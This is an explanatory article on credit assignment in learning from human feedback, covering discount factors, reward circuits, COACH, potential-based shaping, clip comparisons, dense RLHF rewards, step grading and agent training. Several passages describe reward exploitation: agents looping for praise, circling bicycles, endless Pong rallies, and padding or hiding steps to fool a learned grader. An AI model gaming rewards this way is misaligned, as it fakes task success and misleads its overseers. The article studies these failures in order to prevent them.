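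The weakness of this experiment is that the original trainers had worked with agents at γ = 0. Someone training an agent that plans ahead might notice the circling and change how they give reward. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which people trained agents live at different discount factors.

The task was a grid of 30 squares with a shortest path of 19 steps, and the robot took a step every 0.8 seconds. The agents used an algorithm called VI-TAMER, which learns a model of the trainer's rewards as TAMER does but plans ahead with it. It gives every square a value V and repeatedly updates it:

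V(square) = the highest value, over the four moves, of predicted reward + γ × V(next square)

VI-TAMER updated all 30 squares about 40 times per step, so the robot responded almost at once to any change in the reward model. Slow learning was therefore unlikely to explain a failure to reach the goal, and the cause was very probably the quantity the robot was maximising.

Knox and Stone recruited ten people online for each of five discount factors. After removing incomplete or careless sessions, they had 10 trainers at γ = 0, 8 at 0.7, 10 at 0.9, 7 at 0.99 and 7 at 1. Training stopped when the robot had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps. Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. The share of agents that reached the goal all five times was clearly higher at γ = 0 than at γ = 1 (p = 0.0006). The evidence for a difference between 0 and 0.9 was weaker (p = 0.0325), and the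 difference between 0 and 0.7 could easily have been chance (p = 0.4444).

Knox and Stone found that, at each discount factor, the agents that never reached the goal had all received a higher ratio of positive to negative reward than those that did. The ratio separating the two groups fell as the discount factor rose, so trainers of more far-sighted agents had to be harsher to succeed. One person training at γ = 0.9 reported that the robot barely responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked.

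After training, 35 of the 42 reward models (83.3%) contained at least one positive circuit, although the article's preview of its results gives 86.6%. Half of the people who gave more punishment than reward still created one. Agents using these models would repeat the circuit if they maximised return at γ = 1, but many reached the goal in the experiment because they used a lower discount factor.

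The groups were small, but the result supports researchers' existing, unexplained habit of discounting human reward more steeply than programmed reward. Reinforcement learning with programmed rewards rarely uses a discount factor below 0.9, while most earlier systems that learned from human reward used 0.7 to 0.9, and TAMER used 0. One system used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away was 200 steps away and counted for 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, of its full value. Comparing discount factors between tasks therefore requires converting them to discounts per second.

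### Letting the task continue

The agent avoids the goal because the algorithm counts no rewards after the agent gets there. A designer can remove this incentive by making the task continuing. The agent still returns to the start when it reaches the goal, but the algorithm treats the return as an ordinary step and counts the rewards that follow.

In the numerical example, the robot now earns 29 points every 19 steps by following the path, or about 1.5 per step, and still earns 0.5 per step by circling. At γ = 0.99, repeating the path is worth about 148 and circling is worth 50, so the robot goes to the goal.

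In a continuing task, a trainer's general generosity also stops affecting which policy is best. Adding 1 to every reward raises every policy's return by the same amount, 1 / (1 − γ). In an episodic task, the same change adds at most 19 points to a policy that finishes in 19 steps, but it can add far more to one that never finishes.

Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment with a continuing task and 20 to 23 usable trainers at each discount factor. This time the agents did about equally well at every discount factor below 1, and the group at 0.99 had the highest rate of complete success. Knox and Stone describe this as the first successful training of a far-sighted agent by live human reward. More generous feedback was no longer associated with failure, and at discount factors up to 0.9 it was associated with success, as one would expect if people reward good behaviour.

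Treating the task as continuing helps when a trainer is too generous overall, but it doesn't prevent every loop. If the trainer's feedback gives some loop more reward per step than the path to the goal, the agent will still prefer the loop.

It also relied on an algorithm that could update every square many times a second. That is impossible in a large task, so most algorithms concentrate on states near the agent. Knox and Stone tested the effect of this by replacing VI-TAMER's planning with a search that simulated possible futures from the robot's current square. At γ = 0.99 in the continuing task, the median agent using this search took 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. Agents using this search were also much less likely to reach the goal ten times (p = 0.0001).

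This probably happened because all the values started at 0. Positive rewards raised the values of squares near the robot, while distant squares, including those around the goal, stayed at 0. The robot therefore tended to stay where it was, so the trainer could never reward it for moving near the goal. Starting every square with a high value would make the robot explore, but Knox and Stone expected this to frustrate trainers, who would see it ignore their feedback for a long time.

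Mountain Car showed a similar limit. Making the task continuing rather than episodic improved performance at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, by as much as 153 steps per attempt at 0.99. But agents still did especially badly above 0.9. The best average result came at 0.7, and it wasn't reliably better than the result at 0.

Giving only negative reward is a simpler solution when reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode, because an agent that loses points at every step does best by ending it quickly. Knox and Stone added a pit closer to the start than the goal. In the episodic version, an agent that receives only punishment would do best by repeatedly falling into the pit. VI-TAMER again did best when the task was continuing. In the episodic version, the agents with weaker, local planning did better than VI-TAMER, perhaps because they were worse at finding positive circuits.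 A more capable planner can therefore make the result worse when the trainer's rewards contain a positive circuit.

### What a short-sighted agent misses

Knox and Stone recommended short-sighted learning for practical systems because large tasks need the kind of local updates that caused problems in their experiments. But a robot at γ = 0 learns only which steps the trainer approved of, so its actions in unfamiliar situations are guesses.

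They measured this drawback using agents from the continuing experiment that had learned to reach the goal five times. In one test, they started each agent from each of ten squares that were off the best path. Of the 19 agents trained at a discount factor of 0.99, 18 reached the goal from all ten squares, and agents trained at lower discount factors succeeded less often. In another test, they blocked the usual path two squares before the goal. Nine of the 19 agents trained at 0.99 found another way, compared with one of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower values.

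The far-sighted agents seem to have learned where the goal was as well as how to get there. The off-path test is weaker evidence of this, because agents with different discount factors may have visited different squares during training. That difference is less able to explain the blocked-path results, but even with a discount factor of 0.99, more than half the agents failed that test.

### Incentives or messages

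If trainers mean their rewards as labels, it is unsurprising that they create positive circuits. A person who approves of a dog's every step towards the house has no reason to add up what the dog would earn by walking there and back. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people teach this way.

They compared two kinds of learner. A reward-maximising learner accumulates reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. A learner of the other kind, which they call action-signalling, assumes that the teacher has a target policy in mind and uses each reward as evidence about it:

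probability of a target policy, given the feedback ∝ its prior probability × the probability of that feedback if it were the target

Suppose the learner considers two routes, A and B, equally likely to be correct, and expects a teacher to reward a correct step 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. If the teacher rewards a step that belongs only to route A, the probability that A is correct rises from 50% to 90%. A second reward for the same step raises it to about 99%. More rewards make the learner more certain of the route, but give it no reason to go back and repeat the step for reward.

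In the task, people taught a virtual dog to walk to a house on a three-by-three grid. The dog started in the bottom left corner, and the correct route ran up the left side and along the top. The dog had to avoid the other four squares, which were a garden. After each step, people gave feedback using a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1), through scolding, no response and praise, to a few treats (+1).

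A dog can go up twice, right once, down twice through the garden, and left back to the start. A teacher who only marks steps as right or wrong would reward the first three steps, punish the two into garden squares, and reward the last because it leaves the garden. With full rewards of +1 and full punishments of −1, the loop earns 4 − 2 = +2. A teacher trying to motivate a reward-maximising dog would have to keep the loop from earning a positive total, either by giving smaller rewards or by punishing more.

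In the first experiment, 39 people judged all 24 possible steps on the grid, each taken by a different dog. The loop earned an average of +1.20. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) had reported this experiment earlier, with a net reward for the loop in the feedback of 36 people. The 2019 article reanalyses the same data, so the two publications aren't independent evidence. People also didn't seem to assume that the punishments would outweigh the praise for a dog. Of the 39, 35 thought the dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to getting nothing.

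In a 2015 analysis, Ho and colleagues sorted people by their pattern of feedback. They found 15 who rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, and 16 who rewarded the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. Only one person's feedback looked designed for a reward maximiser. A learner that treats each reward as marking a correct step would wrongly learn from the 16 that walking in either direction along the path is correct.

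Two further experiments tested whether trainers stop giving loops a net reward once a learner no longer needs encouragement. Both used a dog that improved over several days whatever people did. After it had performed perfectly for two days, the researchers made it walk round the loop. The loop earned an average of +0.67, and 24 of 37 people still gave it a net reward. In a longer version, with 41 people and seven perfect days, the average was +0.19 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.55), so there may have been no net reward. People praised correct steps less than before but hadn't stopped.

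People praised a correct step less on the seventh perfect day than on the first, though it was just as correct. This counts against the idea that they use rewards purely as fixed labels. They also don't seem to have reduced their praise deliberately to remove the loop, since they could have done that at once by punishing the garden steps more heavily.

The strongest evidence comes from three experiments in which the learner responded to the feedback. Each had 180 participants, divided among four reward-maximising algorithms and two action-signalling ones. Participants had ten days to teach the learner, with at most ten steps a day. In earlier simulations, this was enough time to teach every algorithm if the teacher rewarded arrival highly and punished entering the garden or walking backwards.

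People taught all the learners to stay on the path. But the reward maximisers often walked back and forth on it to collect praise, and people were much more successful at teaching the action-signalling learners to enter the house. The result held whether or not the dogs sometimes took random steps, and also when the learner was a virtual child. People didn't reduce their rewards for intermediate steps any more when the learner was exploiting those rewards. In one experiment, they gave slightly more of them to the reward maximisers that could plan ahead, which were the best at exploiting them.

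The Ho experiments show what people do by default in a task designed to separate incentives from messages, but people may still be able to adapt. Participants had at most 100 steps and weren't told how the learner worked. In Knox and Stone's episodic grid task, which allowed 300 steps, most people training at γ = 0.99 or above gave more punishment than reward. Some of them may have learned to be harsher, though a robot that keeps circling also gets more punishment from someone whose standards haven't changed.

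### Feedback that depends on current behaviour

The fading praise suggests that trainers respond to the learner's progress as well as to the action. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* by showing people the same action but varying the learner's earlier behavior.

Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green squares. The researchers told them that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. In the first two attempts, a bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a long route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third attempt, every dog took the long route. The researchers compared the responses, on a scale from −50 to 50, that people gave to the first step of this third attempt.

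| Behaviour in the first two attempts | Mean response to the same step | Median response |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. The bad group differed from each of the other two (p < 0.01), but the alright and good groups didn't differ reliably. An algorithm that treats the feedback as a fixed label for this step would therefore receive contradictory labels, even if every trainer wanted the same final behaviour.

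MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that human feedback resembles an action's advantage, meaning how much better its return is than the current policy's average. Suppose a robot can make three moves from a square, with returns of 2, 5 and 8. If it nearly always makes the worst move, the middle move has an advantage of about 5 − 2 = +3. Once it nearly always makes the best move, the middle move's advantage is about 5 − 8 = −3. The best move's advantage shrinks from about +6 to about 0 as the robot adopts it, so praise for it should fade.

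The experiment supports this only in part. An alright dog that repeats its usual behaviour is neither better nor worse than before, so the advantage of its first step is 0, but people gave that step the lowest average score. They may have expected the dog to improve by the third attempt and judged it against that expectation instead of its past behaviour. Rising expectations may also explain why Ji and Chen found that trainers became more demanding.

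Fading praise can harm an algorithm that stores feedback as labels. Say a trainer first gives an acceptable move +0.5, then gives a better move +1 and gradually reduces this to +0.2 as the robot masters it. The predicted reward for the better move eventually drops below 0.5, and the robot goes back to the acceptable one. MacGlashan and colleagues report that in their robot trials, TAMER once unlearned a behaviour because it couldn't handle diminishing rewards.

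### How COACH learns from comments

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), their algorithm, changes the policy directly and never builds a model of the trainer's rewards. The policy has adjustable numbers θ (theta), and π(s, a) is the probability that it chooses action a in state s. After feedback f, the basic update is

change in θ = α × f × (gradient of π(s, a)) / π(s, a)

The gradient is the direction of change in θ that raises the action's probability fastest, and α sets the step size. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the agent trying unlikely actions less often.

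Suppose a policy has a single parameter θ and moves left with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−θ)). At θ = 0, the probability is 0.5, and its gradient divided by the probability is also 0.5. With α = 0.4, feedback of +1 raises θ by 0.2 and the probability of moving left to about 0.55. Feedback of −1 would lower the probability to about 0.45. Zero feedback leaves θ unchanged, so a trainer can gradually stop praising a learned behaviour without erasing it.

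The "convergent" in the name refers to a guarantee. If the trainer's feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy improves until it reaches a local optimum, where no small change would make it better. The guarantee also holds if the feedback equals the expected return after the action, or that return minus any amount that is the same for every action in the state. So with the basic update, a trainer who adds the same extra reward to all four moves from a square does no harm on average. To give exact advantages, the trainer would have to know the agent's policy, but in practice they can only estimate it by watching the agent.

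A version for fast tasks adds the shift of d steps and the eligibility trace, e. At every step, it makes two updates:

e ← λ × e + (gradient of π) / π, for the action taken d steps ago

θ ← θ + α × f × e

The arrow means "becomes". The number λ (lambda) sets how quickly an action's share of the feedback shrinks with age. At λ = 0.9, an action five steps older than the one at the shift gets 0.9⁵, or 59%, as much feedback. Trainers can also press a key several times to strengthen the signal.

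MacGlashan and colleagues used this version to train five behaviours on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. It made a decision every 33 milliseconds from noisy camera features that the trainer couldn't see, so a person's feedback would typically arrive about 6 to 24 decisions late. The trials show that COACH can work on a physical robot at this speed, but as a case study they don't establish how reliably a new group of trainers would succeed.

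### When COACH gets labels instead

The guarantee depends on people giving the right kind of feedback, but many of Ho and colleagues' participants gave feedback that was closer to labels. When labels are combined with an eligibility trace, the agent can learn the opposite of what the person meant to teach.

Imagine a junction in the grid. The correct turn leads into an unfamiliar corridor, where the robot still makes the right move only a quarter of the time. The wrong turn leads into a corridor that it already handles perfectly. The trainer gives +1 for every right move and −1 for every wrong one. In the unfamiliar corridor, the average feedback is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per move. Counting the next three moves at λ = 0.9, the feedback credited to each turn is

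correct turn: 1 − 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73) = −0.22

wrong turn: −1 + 1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73) = +1.44

COACH would make the wrong turn more likely, although the trainer labelled every move correctly. Advantages wouldn't cause this error, because they measure each move against the current policy's average. The feedback in either corridor would average 0, and the turn would be left with its own score. With labels, the designer can avoid the error by using a short trace, but a short trace covers less of the uncertainty about the trainer's delay.

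If feedback represents the task's own reward, a trainer might press the key only when the robot reaches the goal. The basic update then strengthens only the last of the 19 steps. With a trace at λ = 0.9, the first step gets 0.9¹⁸, or 15%, as much credit as the last. The robot may still learn, but much more slowly than if the trainer had given feedback on each step.

### Finding out what your trainers mean

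The best learning rule depends on the trainers, so a designer can test the trainers before choosing a rule. The agent should follow a script during the test, as in the dog experiments. Otherwise its behaviour will change with the feedback, and two trainers will judge different actions.

| Scripted behaviour | If reward is an incentive | If reward is a label | If reward is a comment on progress |
|---|---|---|---|
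| The agent walks round a loop | Feedback adds up to zero or less | Feedback may add up to more than zero | The total falls as the agent improves |
| The agent takes the same mediocre step after bad or good behaviour | Similar feedback | Similar feedback | More positive after bad behaviour |
| The agent performs perfectly many times | Reward for finishing continues | Praise for each step continues | Praise fades |

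Fading praise could also mean that the trainer is bored. To check, the script can include an obvious mistake near the end, followed by a recovery. A bored trainer will probably ignore both, while someone commenting on progress should punish the mistake and praise the recovery.

Testing the same step after different histories requires enough trainers to average out individual differences. In MacGlashan and colleagues' data, responses within a group had a standard deviation of 20 to 25 points, about as large as the difference between the bad and good groups. Roughly 20 trainers per group would usually be enough to detect an effect of that size. A designer with only one or two trainers can repeat the comparison on several steps, in random order, and look at each person separately. Looking at each person separately is also useful in a larger group, because Ho and colleagues' clusters included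 trainers who labeled each step and trainers who praised staying on the path, and an average would describe neither kind.

If the total feedback around a loop is positive, the agent shouldn't maximise long-term reward in an episodic task. The designer can set the discount factor γ to 0 or, if the task is small enough to plan across every state, make the task continuing. If trainers praise a step after one history and punish the same step after another, an algorithm such as COACH is a better fit than one that stores fixed labels. If the results are mixed, it may be easier to instruct the trainers, for instance to judge each step only by whether it was correct, and then run the script again to check that they follow the instruction.

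The designer can also fit a reward model to the recorded feedback and train simulated agents on it at several discount factors, as Knox and Stone did with the Mountain Car records. An agent that collects more predicted reward while finishing the task less often has probably found a positive circuit, a loop of behavior that earns net positive reward. This check takes no extra time from the trainers, but it can't show how they would respond to seeing the agent circle, so the chosen discount factor still needs a short live trial.

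## Giving credit within long tasks

When a trainer responds to an action within seconds by pressing a key, the agent has only a short stretch of behaviour to credit or blame. Many agents instead get a single judgement after a long task. A language model writes an answer as hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words), and a reward model scores the finished answer. A shopping agent may take thirty steps on a website before anyone can tell whether it bought the right thing.

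*Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing et al., 2026) describes two mistakes that occur when an algorithm passes the final reward back to every step. The algorithm strengthens pointless steps in successful attempts and weakens useful steps in failed ones. Discounting doesn't help, because it weights steps only by how close they are to the final reward. Suppose a household agent fetches a mug by walking to the kitchen, searching an empty drawer, searching the same drawer again and taking the mug from a shelf. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a final reward of 1 gives the four steps returns of 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so the second search of the drawer gets more credit than the walk to the kitchen.

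More attempts will eventually correct this, because useful steps occur more often in successes than in failures. But if an agent succeeds in 60% of the attempts that include a certain step and in 50% of those that don't, it takes about 200 attempts of each kind for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error. If the step adds only 5 percentage points, it takes about 800 of each.

### Paying for progress

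Reward shaping means adding intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) used it to train an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent that can barely balance will hardly ever reach a distant goal by chance, so it would learn very little from a reward given only at the goal.

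In one project's first experiments, an agent received a reward for riding towards the goal but no punishment for riding away. It rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to a passage quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016).

Circling earned reward for the same reason that the grid robot could collect points by stepping back and forth. With a reward of 1 for every metre gained towards a goal 1,000 metres away, each lap of a circle with a radius of 30 metres earns about 60. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 in shaping rewards, and the circling agent passes that total on its seventeenth lap. A trainer might notice this positive circuit and become stricter, but the formula gives the same reward on every lap.

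### Why a potential makes loops worthless

The natural repair is to charge the agent for moving away as much as it earns for moving closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the general form of this idea. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s) (phi), its potential, which might be higher nearer the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the original reward plus

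F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that, for any potential, adding this reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. If the designer knows nothing else about the task, no other form of added reward guarantees this.

The reason becomes clear from adding up F along a path. For three steps through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted sum is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

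Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel (a telescoping sum). At γ = 1, a path of any length that returns to its starting point earns Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₀) = 0.

An agent moves through a loop of three states, A, B and C, and gets closer to a goal when it moves from A to B or from B to C. From C it can go back to A or enter the goal, which ends the task and gives an original reward of 10. One designer adds 1 for every step closer and nothing for a step back. Another uses potentials of 0 for A, 1 for B, 2 for C and 0 for the goal. The table gives the agent's rewards, including the 10 at the goal.

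| Step | Progress bonus, γ = 1 | Potential, γ = 1 | Potential, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B to C | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C back to A | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| C to the goal | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Return from one lap, starting at A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Return from going to the goal, starting at A | 13 | 10 | 8.1 |

With the progress bonus, the agent earns 14 for seven laps, more than the 13 it earns for finishing. With the potential, it earns nothing for laps and the same for finishing as it would without shaping. At γ = 0.9 that is 8.1, because the reward of 10 arrives on the third step and is discounted to 0.81 of its value.

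The potential is set to 0 at every state where the task ends, even the goal, which is the best place to be. Any potential left over at the end would be an extra reward for finishing in that state. If the task could also end in a pit with a high potential, the agent might gain by falling in.

The agent's starting state also doesn't affect its choice. At γ = 0.9, the shaped return from B is −1 for circling forever and 8 for going to the goal. Without shaping, the returns are 0 and 9, so shaping lowers both by 1, the potential of B. In general, shaping lowers the return of every action in a state by Φ(s), so the actions' ranking and advantages stay the same. Klassen points out that this is true under any policy, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

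### Choosing the potential

The ideal potential of a state is the return the best policy would get from that state. The shaped reward for an action then equals, on average, the action's advantage relative to the best policy. This is 0 for the best action and negative for a worse one, so even an agent with γ = 0 could choose correctly, because the potential already handles all the long-range credit assignment.

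The designer doesn't know these returns before training, so they have to be estimated. In one of Ng and colleagues' grid tasks, the agent lost 1 point per move, and each move went in the intended direction with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise in a random direction. They estimated that the agent would make about 0.8 squares of progress per move, so a square 10 squares from the goal had a potential of −10/0.8 = −12.5. In another grid, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The estimate depended on how many of these five subgoals it had reached. After two, the estimated remaining loss was half that of the whole task.

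A bad estimate can slow learning down, but it doesn't change which policy is best. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent that uses the potential as its initial predicted returns. The potential therefore works like a first guess, which experience can correct. Experience doesn't correct a progress bonus, because the agent receives it on each lap.

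However, if the original reward favours the wrong behaviour, potential-based shaping preserves that preference and may help the agent find the behaviour sooner. The boat that circled for points was rewarded with its game's own score, so adding a potential would have left circling just as attractive. The theorem covers only returns, so an agent that stops training early may still behave differently because of the shaping.

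### Comparing clips

Reward shaping requires a formula for progress, which nobody has for a backflip. Christiano and colleagues had people compare clips of behaviour instead, which requires only that a person can recognise better behaviour. A clip's score is an undiscounted sum of rewards, so a good moment counts the same wherever it occurs in the clip.

The reward model can still learn which moment mattered. Suppose a robot walks to a table in two clips, then picks up a cup in one and knocks it over in the other. If the walking is the same in both, the reward for walking cancels out, and the person's choice between the clips affects only the rewards for those last two actions. Another pair of clips can compare walking with standing still.

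Christiano and colleagues found that the model learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame. With single frames, they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results in the robotics tasks. People also took a while to understand very short clips, whereas for longer clips the judging time grew roughly in proportion to length. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips for which this proportion held, so they used clips of one to two seconds.

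Christiano and colleagues trained agents with 700 comparisons that came close to agents trained on the true reward in all eight simulated robotics tasks. With 1,400 computer-generated comparisons based on the true reward, their agents did slightly better than agents trained on that reward directly. They suggest that the reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, which is a form of shaping. In the racing game Enduro, where random play rarely leads to overtaking another car, people also shaped the reward by giving credit for partial progress. This helped an agent beat a standard algorithm that learned from the game's score.

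This kind of shaping isn't derived from a potential function, so a mistake in the reward model can change the best policy. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, because the reward model had captured only part of the game. They played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

Clip comparisons also leave part of the credit assignment to the person. If the benefit of a move comes ten seconds later, a two-second clip won't show it, so the person has to know that the move was good. Agents trained by people never got past the first level of the game Qbert, possibly because its short clips were confusing. Clips also usually start from different situations, so a person may prefer the one where the robot started in a better position. If two behaviours always occur together, the model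 can't learn which one people liked, however many comparisons it gets.

### Spreading one score over an answer

In RLHF for language models, usually only the last token gets a reward for quality. The KL penalty applies to each token, but it doesn't depend on how good the answer is.

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the final score using information that the reward model already produces. Most reward models are transformers, neural networks that combine information from different tokens using attention weights. A token with a larger weight contributes more to the mixture from which the network calculates its result. Chan and colleagues take the weights from the last layer, average them over the layer's parallel attention units and rescale them to add up to 1 over the answer. Each token then gets

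token reward = attention weight × score of the whole answer

If an answer has a score of 2 and four tokens with weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, the token rewards are 0.2, 0.4, 1.2 and 0.2, which add up to 2. A designer can also spread only part of the score across the tokens and give the rest at the end of the answer.

At γ = 1, the return for the whole answer is the same as before, so the best answer is still the best. Chan and colleagues prove this with the shaping theorem, using the final score multiplied by the attention weights of the tokens so far as the potential. Since the final score depends on tokens that the model hasn't written yet, the unchanged return is a simpler explanation of why the method is safe. This argument fails at a lower discount factor, because an answer would then have a higher return if its most heavily weighted tokens came near the beginning.

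They tested the method on three tasks. GPT-2, a small model, learned to write positive film reviews, a 6-billion-parameter model summarised online posts, and a 7-billion-parameter model answered single questions as an assistant. They compared the method with ordinary RLHF, which gives one reward at the end, and with dividing the score evenly among all tokens. The figures are average rewards during training with 95% confidence intervals, so they reflect how fast a model learned as well as how good it became.

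| Task | Divided by attention | Divided evenly | One final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 7.21 ± 0.39 |
| Summaries | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.03 ± 0.13 |
| Answers to questions | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 5.78 ± 0.14 |

The attention method clearly helped with film reviews, where it reached ordinary RLHF's highest reward in less than half as many steps. For summaries, the intervals overlap. On the question-answering task, dividing the reward evenly across tokens accounts for 0.66 of the 0.77-point improvement, even though it uses no information about which tokens mattered.

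Dividing the reward evenly can help when the model writes longer text. Chan and colleagues made a model write film reviews within four length ranges, from 20–30 tokens to 140–160. As the reviews got longer, ordinary RLHF became less stable and more of its training runs failed, while all the methods that gave a reward at every token remained stable. The learning algorithm relies on a forecast of the reward still to come, and in the question-answering task this forecast was much more accurate when the rewards were spread out. However, the researchers didn't search extensively for settings that might have made ordinary RLHF stable.

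Higher reward from a reward model may not mean better answers, so the researchers also used AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic judge whose results correlate closely with people's. In its comparisons, the assistant trained with attention beat the ordinary one 69% of the time. The researchers found no sign that the method made over-optimisation of the reward model worse, but they had not studied this fully.

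Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the final score. The method can therefore identify which tokens the score was based on, but not which of them were good. Suppose an answer contains a correct explanation and then an insult, and its score is −1. If the explanation has 40% of the attention, it gets −0.4, and training discourages the correct explanation.

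### Grading steps or outcomes

A grader who judges each step separately can reward the explanation and punish the insult. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) compared this process-based feedback with outcome-based feedback, which depends only on the final answer. The results depended on whether the researchers counted wrong final answers or mistakes in the reasoning.

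Suppose a model has to work out how many eggs remain if someone buys three boxes of 12 and breaks 6. It writes that 3 × 12 = 35, that 5 eggs broke and that 35 − 5 = 30. Outcome grading rewards this solution because the final answer is correct, but step grading catches both mistakes.

Outcome grading achieved a low rate of wrong answers with fewer labels. Step grading, or an approximation of it, helped reduce mistakes in the reasoning as well. The article therefore recommends outcome grading when the designer has a reliable and complete measure of success, and step grading otherwise. Correct reasoning may also matter for its own sake, for example in teaching.

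Step grading gives the agent something more to exploit, which is the designer's rule for combining step scores. Suppose the grader gives 0.9 to any step that looks correct. The table compares a solution of five such steps with one that adds fifteen trivial steps, such as repeating known facts.

| Combined score | 5 steps | 20 steps | What the agent can exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 | 18 | More steps earn more, whether or not they help |
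| Average | 0.9 | 0.9 | Trivial steps can hide a mistake |
| Product | 0.59 | 0.12 | Packing the work into fewer steps pays |
| Lowest score | 0.9 | 0.9 | Leaving out a difficult step is safer than trying it |

An average can hide a mistake. If one of the five scores is changed to 0.1, the average falls to 0.74, but adding the fifteen trivial steps brings it back up to 0.86. With a sum, padding raises the reward even if the grader never makes an error, because the trivial steps are correct. The bicycle's progress bonus had the same flaw.

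A learned grader adds its own weaknesses. If it saw few confidently stated mistakes in training, it may give a high score to a wrong step that is worded like a correct one. The agent may also learn to leave the crucial inference unstated, so that the grader has nothing to mark as false. Checking the final answer would catch many of these failures, which is a reason to keep that check even when a grader scores every step.

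The shaping theorem suggests a safer way to use the scores, which is to have the grader estimate the probability that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer and to use that estimate as the potential. At γ = 1, a step that raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.8 earns 0.3, and a step that repeats a known fact and leaves it at 0.5 earns nothing. If the potential is 0 once the solution ends, even a biased grader can't change which policy is best for the final-answer reward. This works only if the grader's rules stay fixed during training. It also doesn't help if the reasoning itself has to be correct, because the solution with the 30 eggs would still earn the full reward for its final answer.

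### Agents that act for dozens of steps

An agent using a website or a simulated house gets a response from its environment after every action, unlike a language model writing an answer. These responses offer another way to judge individual steps.

GRPO, a common training algorithm for language models, makes several attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Every step in an attempt gets the same credit. Newer methods such as GiGPO and GraphGPO also compare steps taken in similar situations. For example, suppose five attempts reach a closed fridge. Three open it, and two of those three succeed. The two attempts that walk away both fail. The success rate is 0.4 across all five attempts, 0.67 after opening the fridge, and 0 after walking away. Training therefore makes opening the fridge more likely overall, even though one attempt that opened it failed.

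Huo and colleagues added information from the environment's responses to this kind of comparison. Their method, EFCA, combines signals over three timescales. The long-term signal is the usual discounted return from the final outcome. The short-term signal is +1 if the response to an action contains a phrase such as "You open", −1 if it contains one such as "Nothing happens", and 0 otherwise. The medium-term signal looks back over a fixed number of recent steps. It is −1 if all the responses were negative, a smaller penalty if none was positive, and 0 otherwise. The method then calculates

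weight = 1 + k × (a × short-term signal + b × medium-term signal)

new return = weight × old return

where k, a and b are settings, and the weight has to stay within fixed limits. In separate tests of each setting, the best values were k = 0.4, a = 1.5 and b = 0.8. With these, a positive response gives a weight of 1.6 and a negative response a weight of 0.4. A further failure after a run of failures would reduce it to 0.08, before the limits apply. In the mug example, if the second search of the drawer produced "Nothing happens", its return would drop from 0.9 to 0.36.

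They tested EFCA on ALFWorld, which contains 3,827 household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated shop with over 1.1 million products. Agents could take at most 50 steps in ALFWorld and 30 in WebShop. The figures below are averages over three random seeds for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. HGPO is the method that EFCA modifies.

| Method | ALFWorld score | WebShop success rate (%) | WebShop product match |
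|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.9 | 71.4 | 84.7 |
| GiGPO | 90.9 | 73.8 | 87.9 |
| GraphGPO | 92.7 | 78.7 | 89.3 |
| HGPO | 92.0 | 71.5 | 85.6 |
| EFCA | 95.3 | 75.9 | 89.8 |

The largest gain in ALFWorld came from comparing individual steps at all. GiGPO, which does this, scored 13 points more than GRPO. EFCA improved on HGPO by 3.3 points. In WebShop, GraphGPO bought the right product more often, while EFCA's purchases matched the instructions slightly better on average. With a 7-billion-parameter model, EFCA scored 96.0 in ALFWorld and GraphGPO scored 95.3, a difference smaller than the variation between GraphGPO's runs. Huo and colleagues also report a gain of 4 points over HGPO at this size, but the figure is doubtful because their table gives HGPO identical results for both models.

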